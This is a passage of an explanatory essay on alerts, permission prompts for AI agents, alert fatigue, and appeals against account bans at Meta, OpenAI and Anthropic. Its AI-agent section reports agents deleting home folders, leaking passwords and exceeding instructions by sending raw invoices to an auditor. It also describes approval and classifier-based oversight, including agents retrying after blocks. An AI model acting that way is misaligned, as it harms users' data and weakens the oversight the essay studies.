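Every operator that asks recipients to check a result has to decide what to do if they don't reply. According to Extraco Banks' *How will I be contacted with a Fraud Alert?*, the bank sends a text, then an email if it hears nothing for five minutes, and phones after another five. If it hasn't reached the customer after 20 minutes, it disables the card. Happy Bank warns that it may also temporarily hold the card of a customer who doesn't respond, and could then decline legitimate purchases.

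Michigan's unemployment agency also acted when people didn't reply, but it recorded a finding of fraud and demanded money. The banks only stop further payments until they reach the customer, which is much easier to reverse. Stopping payments can still be serious for someone who is abroad with one card and no phone signal.

Silence has the opposite effect with many login alerts, because the service has already let somebody in. The service emails the account holder to say they should change the password if they don't recognise the login. If they do nothing, any intruder keeps access. In the terms used earlier, the customer with a blocked card is in the loop, while the account holder is only on the loop.

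*Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people check login notifications. Participants signed up for what they thought was a study of spatial reasoning and created an account. A week later, 119 of them received an email about a login they had not made. Only 26 (22 percent) changed their password. Some of the others hadn't understood the email or thought it looked suspicious, and 11 said they had logged in themselves. None of the 110 people alerted to their own login changed their password.

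The account mattered little to the participants, so people would probably react more often to an alert from their bank. But only seven said they did nothing because the account mattered little to them. An operator that counts an unanswered login alert as confirmation would have been wrong about most of these people.

CommBank uses a stronger check for its online banking, asking customers to confirm a login attempt through the app (CommBank, 2025). A stolen password alone may therefore not be enough to get in. If a customer answers that the attempt wasn't theirs, CommBank prompts them to choose a new password.

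### Fake alerts and who bears the loss

Criminals copy these texts because people are used to answering them. The FBI's *Cybercriminals Trick Victims into Transferring Funds to "Reverse" Instant Payments* describes one such scheme. The victim gets a text asking them to reply yes or no to whether they attempted a payment of, say, $5,000, and truthfully replies "no". Someone then calls from what looks like the bank's number, claims to work in its fraud department and offers to reverse the payment. The caller talks the victim through steps that actually send money to the criminals.

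The victim has answered the question correctly but is mistaken about who asked it, and knowing their own spending doesn't help them identify the sender. The FBI (2024) was still warning customers in Louisiana about such texts in December 2024. AARP, an American organisation for older people, quotes Emma Fletcher, a researcher at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "People are accustomed to getting texts from banks to prevent fraud."

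People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, according to the FTC, and some of the costliest cases began with a fake security alert. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* counts more than 5,100 complaints and $262 million in losses from one type of bank impersonation between January and November 2025. In its alert *Bank Impersonation Scams*, the FCC, America's telecommunications regulator, advises people to hang up and call the number on the back of their card, and says that banks never ask customers to move money to protect it.

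The law treats a payment made by a thief differently from one the victim was tricked into making. In the United States, a customer whose debit card is stolen generally loses at most $50 if they report it within two business days of noticing, and at most $500 if they report it later, although they can lose more if they don't report fraudulent payments on a statement within 60 days. These limits usually don't cover someone whom a caller tricked into sending money. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most victims of such tricks, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives British banks a stronger reason to make their own messages hard to imitate.

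### What an AI agent shows its user

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending emails. Before a risky step, it may stop and ask the user to allow or deny the action.

The request often shows the recipient too little to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of a routine command to build a program. The user sees the command, but not that a malicious component will read their private login key during the build. The paper draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deleted home folders and leaked passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the damage was permanent.

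An action can also look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The file has an ordinary name and is going to the right person, so the user has no reason to refuse unless they remember how the agent made it.

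Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
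| The same information, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals but doubled the time the volunteers took. The last improvement, from 33 to 24 percent, could be due to chance. Even with the best version, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe.

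Developers have a similar problem with real agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants understood what they could see and review, such as changed files, but were less sure what the agent did with their data.

A user might try to avoid constant questions by setting rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action approved 40 percent of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of their rules only postponed the decision. They then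 approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions that came up.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but might be useful. About a third of those who checked every action let it read their bank transactions or private messages, which is harder to explain.

### What happens by default

The user's first decision is often whether to receive requests at all. Zhong and colleagues found that three of the six programming agents they compared asked by default before changing a file in the user's project, while the other three made the change without asking. Claude Code was originally one of the stricter agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default that required approval for every file change and command.

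In August 2026 Anthropic changed that default to "auto mode" for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this review, since the user can inspect and undo the edits later. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user, or stop if it is running where nobody can answer.

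Many users had already moved in this direction. The Decoder reports Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to stopping them partway through. Interrupting works for a mistake that unfolds slowly, but a user can't interrupt a deletion that takes a tenth of a second.

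Other agents finish the work and then ask the user to accept it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the damage stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject it. The method can't take back a sent email or a leaked password. It also depends on the user reading what they accept, and Salerno and colleagues cite research in which code changes co-written by AI got fewer reviews and comments than changes written by people alone.

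### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article reported 93 percent. As with employees who confirm flags, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests.

Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous. One reads carefully and rejects those 30. The other rejects 30 at random and stops about one dangerous action on average. Both have an approval rate of 97 percent, so the rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous requests. It does limit how many they can have caught. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, a user who rejected only 30 must have approved at least 20 dangerous ones. The rate also measures the burden on users, since 97 of every 100 interruptions ended in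 approval.

In Anthropic's data, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. They may simply prefer a different approach, so these rejections don't measure caution. They do suggest that people think about a question when they understand it and have an opinion.

To find out what users miss, someone has to plant dangerous requests, as with the test cases for professional reviewers. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

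Anthropic was testing its own product, and its testers might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues stopped 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the least informative version, but their task was to judge requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were working on something else and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to how people use an agent.

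The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode's classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic attributes most of the misses it examined to the classifier interpreting the user's words too broadly. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user is the best judge of what they agreed to, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

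### Alert fatigue

Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more requests. This decline is called *alert fatigue*. People pay less attention to warnings as they receive more of them, especially if most turn out to be unimportant. A person with alert fatigue may not trust the alerts at all, unlike a reviewer with automation bias.

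Hospitals have studied this problem for much longer than AI companies. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually override the warning with a click. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) examined three years of warnings at a 793-bed American teaching hospital. Doctors and other staff overrode 73 percent of the warnings about allergies, drug combinations and duplicates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46 to 96 percent.

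As with approvals, a high override rate can reflect good judgment. Nanji and colleagues judged about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate. They judged 98 percent appropriate for duplicate-drug warnings, which suggests that the software was giving needless warnings, but only about 2 percent for warnings to switch drugs because the patient had weak kidneys. A doctor who has learned to dismiss duplicate-drug warnings may dismiss kidney warnings just as quickly.

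Repetition seems to matter more than workload. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. The researchers found no effect of workload by itself.

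Better timing can help. Mukhopadhyay, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 180 cardiologists and 2,211 heart failure patients who were not taking a recommended drug. Some cardiologists saw an alert about the patient during the appointment, others got messages between appointments that covered several patients at once, and a third group got neither. The cardiologists prescribed the drug to 29.6 percent of patients in the alert group, 15.6 percent in the message group and 11.7 percent in the group that got neither. The alert and the message also differed in form, so timing may not explain the whole difference. But a doctor who reads the alert during the appointment can discuss the drug with the patient and prescribe it at once, without having to remember it later.

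### Test results that reach the patient first

Since April 2021, US rules against withholding health information have led many hospitals to release test results to patients as soon as they are ready. A patient may get a push alert, open the hospital's app and see a value marked "abnormal" before any doctor has looked at it. Nobody has formally asked the patient to check the result, but the patient is left to interpret it alone until the doctor calls.

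An "abnormal" label is easy to misread. Laboratories commonly define the normal range to include 95 percent of healthy people, so software will mark one healthy person in 20 as abnormal on any given test. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal mark is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Doctors know to ignore most small deviations, but patients see only that the result is marked in red.

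Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,139 patients and carers at four American academic medical centres for *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results Through an Online Patient Portal*. About 96 percent preferred to get results immediately, and the share was almost as high among those whose latest result was abnormal. Of the people with abnormal results, 16.5 percent said seeing them before hearing from a clinician had made them more worried, compared with 5 percent of those with normal results.

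Fewer than one in five of those invited took part, and all of them had already looked up results online, so the survey probably missed many people who would rather wait for a call. Giardina, Baldwin and colleagues (2018) found more distress in a smaller study of 95 patients who had received results online. Among those with an abnormal result, 56 percent reported negative emotions and 44 percent called their doctor. Nearly two-thirds of all the patients had received no explanation with the result.

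The findings on preference and worry don't conflict, because people can want information that upsets them. Neither shows whether patients understood their results. A patient can rarely judge whether a liver value is dangerous, but they can notice that nobody has called about it. Casalino, Dunham and colleagues (2009) examined records from 23 American primary care practices and found no record of anyone informing the patient for about one in 14 abnormal results. Direct release lets patients check whether their doctor has followed up, though not whether the laboratory's finding is correct.

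### What the recipient needs

A recipient can check a result only if they know something that bears on it. Bank customers usually know whether they made a payment, unless they share the account. A patient asked to judge a scan, or an office worker asked to judge a line of code, can give an answer but doesn't know enough to check the result. Even recipients who know enough may be unable to use that knowledge if the notification describes the event badly. Markert and colleagues found login alerts that identified a phone as "SM-S908B/DS" when the owner would know it as a Samsung Galaxy S22.

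The recipient also needs enough time to use what they know. A customer at the till can answer a one-line question in seconds, but the volunteers who saw the full history of an agent's actions needed over half a minute for each decision. At that rate, 100 requests a day would take about an hour to answer. An operator that wants careful answers therefore has to ask fewer questions and keep them for actions the recipient can't undo.

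People are more likely to refuse if they can see what would happen instead. A user who can only choose between "allow" and "deny" may fear that "deny" will end the whole task. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, and showing which actions are reversible. A bank customer can instead call a phone number they already have, and a patient could be given a date by which a clinician will call.

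Finally, rejecting the result has to be easy. Of the 72 real login alerts that Markert and colleagues collected, 66 percent included advice to change the password, which takes some effort, while only 9 percent had a button for reporting whether the login was genuine. A one-click report could suspend the session first, and the recipient could change the password later.

Making a warning too hard to override can also be dangerous. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an almost impossible to override warning against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a certain antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order in 57 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent under the usual procedure. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the warning had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

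## How an appeal is filed, reviewed and put right

A bank customer can release a blocked payment with a one-word text, but someone who loses an account usually has to file an appeal and wait. The appeal can fail before anyone considers whether the decision was right.

### From the form to the remedy

People whose only link to the appeal form was inside the lost account may never find the form. Those who do must then prove that the account is theirs. Operators have good reason to require proof, because a thief could otherwise take over an account by appealing as its owner. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in May hackers used Meta's AI customer service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. But the owner of a hacked account may have the most trouble proving ownership, since the intruder has often changed the password and email address.

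An appeal may have a deadline, and the person needs evidence, such as a bank statement if the operator suspects a stolen card. If the notice is vague, they may not know what to send.

A person, a program or both then decide the appeal. The original decision normally stays in force in the meantime. This makes sense for suspected fraud, because a fraudster could otherwise appeal just to gain a few more days. But a shop that sells through Instagram may lose its Christmas trade while it waits. An operator can reduce the harm by blocking new posts but leaving old messages readable, so the owner can still contact customers another way.

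If the appeal succeeds, the account's owner should get back their files, contacts and followers as well as their login. The operator can also look for other people affected by the same fault. Many of them will not have appealed, so this search may be their only chance of getting their accounts back.

### Appeals to Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each have an appeal form for banned users but expect people to reach it in different ways. The table compares the procedures described on their help pages.

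| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the form | Log in to the banned account | Follow the link in the email about the ban, or use a public form if the email is out of reach |
| Proving identity | The login itself | User and organisation IDs |
| Evidence | No list on the help page | Context about how the person used the account; for a suspected break-in, the dates and any unauthorised charges |
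| Reviewer | The Safeguards team "can further investigate" | "Our team will review your request" |
| Deadline for appealing | None stated | None stated |
| Time until a reply | None stated, and longer than normal at present | "As promptly as possible" |
| Access during the appeal | The user can export data, with limits after some violations | None mentioned |

Anthropic requires users to log in to appeal, which is a simple way to prove their identity and saves them from looking up an account number. This doesn't work for someone who can no longer log in, for example because a hacker changed the email address. OpenAI's public form doesn't require a login, and people who never received an email can also contact OpenAI through the chat in its help centre.

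Even after losing an appeal, a banned user can use Anthropic's data export to download their conversations without asking anyone, although Anthropic may restrict what they get, depending on the violation. A researcher with two years of notes in Claude, for example, could keep those notes after losing access.

Anthropic has a separate appeal route for organisations it has put on hold because of unusual activity. A member whose own account is in good standing sees the hold after logging in and can click "Request a review". For a warning, Anthropic gives an email address. OpenAI handles appeals against warnings much like appeals against bans.

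Neither company clearly promises that a person will decide the appeal. Anthropic's "can" leaves room for cases that nobody investigates. OpenAI's "will" is firmer, and a team presumably consists of people, but they might rely on software for the judgment. OpenAI's statement on violence says that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is odd because an appeal should be able to change the outcome, though it may just be loose wording. Neither company says whether someone other than the first reviewer handles the appeal, which matters because people are reluctant to admit that they closed an account by mistake.

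### Complaints from banned ChatGPT users

Several people have complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the procedure failed them. Outsiders can't check these complaints, and people who did break the rules also have a reason to post there.

In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student, Kanon0917, wrote that OpenAI had closed their account on 5 June 2026 and had not answered their appeals for days. The student said OpenAI had already told other users banned at about the same time that it had "incorrectly deactivated" their accounts. The student asked for the same manual review. A forum representative then asked for the ticket number and took up the case through the support system.

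If the student is right about the other users, OpenAI had noticed a fault and corrected it for a group of people, which would be better than restoring one account at a time. But the search may have missed someone, who then had to use a public forum to get a reply.

Two complaints from July 2026 concern appeals that OpenAI turned down. In *Account Deactivated*, a user reports losing an account on 9 July without a clear explanation, then having an appeal rejected with no explanation. In *Request for Human Review*, a user who had recently upgraded to a $200 plan suspected that software had misread some programming tasks. After a first appeal failed, this user asked for a human to look at the case, which implies doubt that a human had already done so.

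Another user, in *False Positive Account Deactivation*, said the notice contained no appeal link, only a general instruction to contact the help centre. OpenAI's help page provides for people without a link, but they have to find that page first.

Molina, too, took Belo's case to the public. When public complaints work better than the official route, people with many followers have an advantage.

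### Correcting an age estimate with new proof

Some mistakes can be corrected without anyone reviewing the original decision, because the affected person can prove the correct fact. For example, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software estimates age using signals such as the topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If it estimates that an adult may be under 18, the account moves to the teenage version, which limits content such as violent or romantic roleplay. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

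An adult whose account was restricted because the software mistook them for a teenager can verify their age with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona, an outside company, checks it and tells OpenAI the result. If Persona confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops estimating that person's age, without having to find out why the software was wrong.

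A selfie may replace one age estimate with another, since OpenAI says it receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona. But the second estimate is based on a face and the first on chat habits, so they should often make different mistakes. For example, someone whose questions about algebra at four in the afternoon suggest a teenager may look 35 in a selfie.

OpenAI deliberately accepts mistakes of this kind. It says in *Building towards age prediction* that it will default to the under-18 version when it isn't confident about someone's age. As in the bank example, this choice weighs the two errors against each other. OpenAI treats putting a teenager in the adult version as the worse error, and a low threshold is easier to defend when adults wrongly put in the under-18 version can get the mistake corrected quickly.

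TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who object to handing over more personal data to correct the record after software got their age wrong. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI never receives either, but the user has to trust both companies. Age verification isn't available to every account, and OpenAI acknowledges a fault in its phone apps that shows the "Verify age" option to people who can't use it.

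The method works poorly for the opposite mistake. If the software classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, only the teenager can verify their age, so a parent who wants this corrected has to persuade a teenager who may prefer the adult version.

OpenAI also says in *Our approach to age prediction* that it learns from experience which signals make its age estimates more accurate, and refines the model accordingly. Verified ages would help because they show which estimates were wrong. The sample would be skewed, though, because adults have a reason to correct a wrong estimate and teenagers with adult access do not.

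New proof can settle a person's age, their address or whether they paid a debt, but it can't show that a violent conversation was part of a novel. Most bans therefore need a real review, in which someone reads the conversation and judges it.

### The dispute over Meta's account bans

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed. A week later, according to a New York Times report that Constantin summarises, Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Notebookcheck adds that Meta never said which post had broken the rules.

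Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success until the New York Times intervened. Meta also restored an influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright, then restored the account again. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

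In September 2026 the Canadian Press reported that Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, had lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and her Instagram accounts. She could reach only AI chatbots at Meta, not a human (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*). *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post citing CBC News, adds that Ault learned within minutes of appealing that Meta had closed her case and that she couldn't appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta's premium subscription, expecting human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket.

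Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account. Meta has not publicly explained the ban, so it isn't clear whether it was a mistake. Her complaint about the appeal is valid either way, because even a user who broke the rules needs to know the accusation to answer it.

When Meta (2026) announced its new AI systems, it said that people would continue to play "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. In a companion article, Meta went further and said that expert teams make the final decision. Constantin writes that Meta had announced it would let AI handle appeals, which doesn't match either statement. But Constantin also reports that Meta later laid off thousands of employees, including people who worked on appeals.

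Meta and the users could both be telling the truth. Software might reject most appeals at an early stage, leaving experts to make the final decision only on the few that get through. A chatbot might close a support request that the user regards as an appeal but Meta doesn't count as one. Or employees, like Cigna's doctors with insurance claims, might confirm refusals so quickly that users assume no person was involved. Meta could settle much of this by publishing the share of these appeals in which an employee opened the account's file.

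The speed of a reply is only weak evidence about who made the decision. It is hard to believe that anyone studied Ault's 20-year-old account within minutes. Hanson's refusal took a week, but the case could have spent that week in a queue before a program rejected it.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said the company's newer AI makes fewer mistakes than human staff and that older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. This is a fair reply to the charge that the new AI banned these people, but it doesn't explain why their appeals failed.

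### What the Oversight Board found

In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, examined a permanent ban for the first time. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The board agreed that Meta was right to close the account.

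The board received more than 750 relevant public comments, most from people who had lost accounts. Many said that they couldn't appeal, never learned the reason or suspected that software had decided everything. Some reported that Meta refused their appeals within moments. The board calls these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, however, board member McConnell describes "a constant drumbeat" of similar complaints.

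The board's rules don't allow it to take these people's cases, so it set out principles for social media companies instead. Users should be able to write down their reasons for appealing and should still be able to see the company's explanation after they lose the account. The board argues that an appeal is not effective if the same inputs go through the same automated process. Companies should also prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially when a single violation is enough for a permanent ban.

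The case also shows how slow review harms victims. The journalist got Meta to act only because she knew people who worked there. Both she and Rodney got a result through personal contacts or a newspaper after the ordinary process hadn't produced one.

Meta welcomed the decision, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that the company promised to respond within two months. The principles are guidance rather than formal recommendations, so Meta can decide how far to follow them.

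### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

Hanson runs her business from an EU country, where the law gives users more rights than Meta's reply suggested. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after they restrict a user's content or account. Under the duties reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay" if the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't justify the measure. It must also give reasons for its answer and tell the user about independent ways to continue the dispute.

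The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A fully automated refusal therefore breaks the rule, however accurate the software is. Supervision could mean that an employee reads each complaint, or that a manager oversees software that drafts thousands of answers. The words "not solely" suggest that a person must take some part in each decision, but they set no minimum. California's standard specifies more exactly what a reviewer must know and be able to do.

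If the quoted sentence was all that Meta told Hanson about further options, the reply lacked the notice of out-of-court settlement that Article 20 requires. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent body certified by an EU country. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users may choose any body certified for that type of dispute. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, they don't have to complain to the platform first or pay its costs if they lose. Small companies don't have to cooperate with these bodies.

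Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act may not help people whom AI companies ban. These articles apply to online platforms, meaning services that store users' material and spread it to the public. A private conversation with Claude or ChatGPT doesn't obviously fit that definition. A banned person in the EU might have a better chance under Article 22 of the GDPR, if software alone made the decision and the effect was serious enough.

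### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and charges users nothing. Its staff first check whether the dispute is one they can handle, then ask the platform for the material and judge whether the platform followed its own rules. The process takes 65 days on average.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. It began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 of them by March 2026. Over 5,000 were within its remit, and the centre obtained the relevant content and decided on the merits in fewer than 150.

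| Type of dispute | Within the centre's remit | Decided after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left online | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The differences in the third column come largely from who holds the evidence. If a platform won't send a post that is still online, the centre can open the link itself. But only the platform has the post that led to a suspension, and the user may not know which post it was. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension cases on Facebook and Instagram.

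Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, although users had supplied the details the platforms had agreed were sufficient. Others sent only the short biography from the user's profile. In some cases platforms argued, wrongly in the centre's view, that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeatedly sharing prohibited content.

The centre waits 30 days for the content and may then issue a *default decision* in the user's favour. Like a court judgment against someone who doesn't turn up, it is based on the missing reply rather than the facts. Default decisions made up 72 percent of the centre's decisions. They can be maddening for banned users, whose accounts may stay closed even though they officially won.

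The account may stay closed because the centre's rulings don't bind the platform, though the law requires platforms to engage with the process in good faith. When a Romanian user disputed a TikTok ban for hate speech, TikTok sent the centre the post, the centre found that it didn't attack a protected group, and TikTok confirmed that it had carried out the ruling. But for most rulings, the centre doesn't know what happened next. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three civil society groups about content left online, and knows of only a handful that a platform carried out.

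A binding ruling would be more useful to the user, but it would also give power over a platform's rules to a private body chosen by the user. The present system leaves binding decisions to the courts, which few people will use over a Facebook account. Even without binding rulings, regulators could insist that platforms send the evidence. Platforms, regulators and the dispute bodies were discussing common standards for this in 2026.

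The 35 percent figure doesn't show how many suspensions were wrong. The platforms supplied content in fewer than 3 percent of the eligible cases, and a platform has more reason to look for the content when it expects to win. The centre also excludes disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. Both exclusions apply to Rodney's problem, so the centre couldn't help someone in the EU with the same problem.

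### Whether AI should decide appeals

The first argument for letting AI decide appeals is the number of cases. According to McConnell, Meta disables billions of accounts a year, so reviewers have an enormous number of cases even if only a tiny share of the owners appeal. Meta says that its support assistant typically answers in under five seconds, and that its newer enforcement systems work in the languages of 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Without AI, a Slovak shopkeeper might wait weeks for a reviewer who reads Slovak.

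AI may also be more consistent than human reviewers. The Oversight Board worries that Meta's criteria for the most serious bans are so broad that the outcome could depend on which reviewer gets the case. Software can apply one standard to everybody, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

Software can also find evidence that a hurried reviewer would miss. Meta describes an AI system that stopped a hacker after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless to a person by itself. Many banned users say that a hacker posted the offending material. A program could confirm this in seconds by searching the whole login history, which an employee with five minutes per case might never check.

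But consistent software also repeats its mistakes. If it bans a beautician because it mistakes a video of her with her daughter for child exploitation, running the video through it again will probably produce the same answer. This example closely resembles Madison Archer's case in Australia in 2025, which SmarterArticles relays from ABC News. Her appeal failed, and Meta apologised and restored her account only after the broadcaster contacted the company.

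A different AI model may not solve the problem if it learned from similar data. Suppose 1,000 wrongly banned people appeal. In 500 cases the software made an ordinary mistake, and in the other 500 it misjudged a kind of content, such as family videos, that the second model also misjudges. The second model corrects 90 percent of the ordinary mistakes and none of the others, for a total of 450. A human reviewer corrects 70 percent of both kinds, for a total of 700.

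| Who decides the appeal | Slips corrected | Blind-spot cases corrected | Accounts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same software with the same data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A second AI model | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| A human reviewer | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| A second AI model, then a human for every refusal | 485 | 350 | 835 |

In a test of only ordinary slips, the second model would score 90 percent and the human 70. An operator could honestly report that its AI was more accurate and still restore fewer accounts after switching to it. These numbers are invented. A model with no shared blind spot would restore 900 accounts. Operators therefore need to test an appeal system on wrongful bans, including ones that the first system made with high confidence. A general accuracy figure, such as Meta's 13 percent fewer mistakes, doesn't show how well a system corrects those bans.

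The last row shows the safest arrangement, in which software may grant an appeal but only a person may refuse it. This saves little work if most appeals are unfounded. Suppose 9,000 rule-breakers also appeal and the second model wrongly lets 2 percent of them back in. It then grants 630 of the 10,000 appeals, and people must still read the other 9,370. Some rule-breakers will also get past the human reviewers, so restoring more accounts also lets more spammers and fraudsters back in.

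An operator that can't afford to have a person read every refusal has to choose which ones a person will read. The Oversight Board's "edge cases" are a natural choice if the term means cases with serious consequences. If it means cases in which the software reports low confidence, the rule misses the worst mistakes, because software can report high confidence even on a type of case it consistently gets wrong. Under that rule, Archer's video wouldn't have reached a person if the software had reported 99 percent confidence.

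It would be better to select cases for human review by what the person stands to lose and whether they have supplied something new. A permanent ban for a single violation should go to a human however high the score is, and so should an appeal with evidence of hacking that the first decision didn't consider. Software could handle appeals against a one-day posting restriction, which would expire before most reviewers opened the file. In the EU, Article 20 would still require some human involvement in rejecting such an appeal.

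## What appeal figures reveal about wrong decisions

An operator can count the appeals it receives and the decisions it reverses. Neither count includes people who got a wrong decision and never appealed, and a reviewer's mistaken refusal of an appeal looks the same in the figures as a correct one. Critics and defenders of an operator both tend to draw conclusions that these figures don't support.

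### Anthropic's bans since July 2024

Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The latest counts are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier ones come from the January 2026 and August 2025 editions of the same page, and from its predecessor, *Platform Security*.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of bans reversed |
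|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

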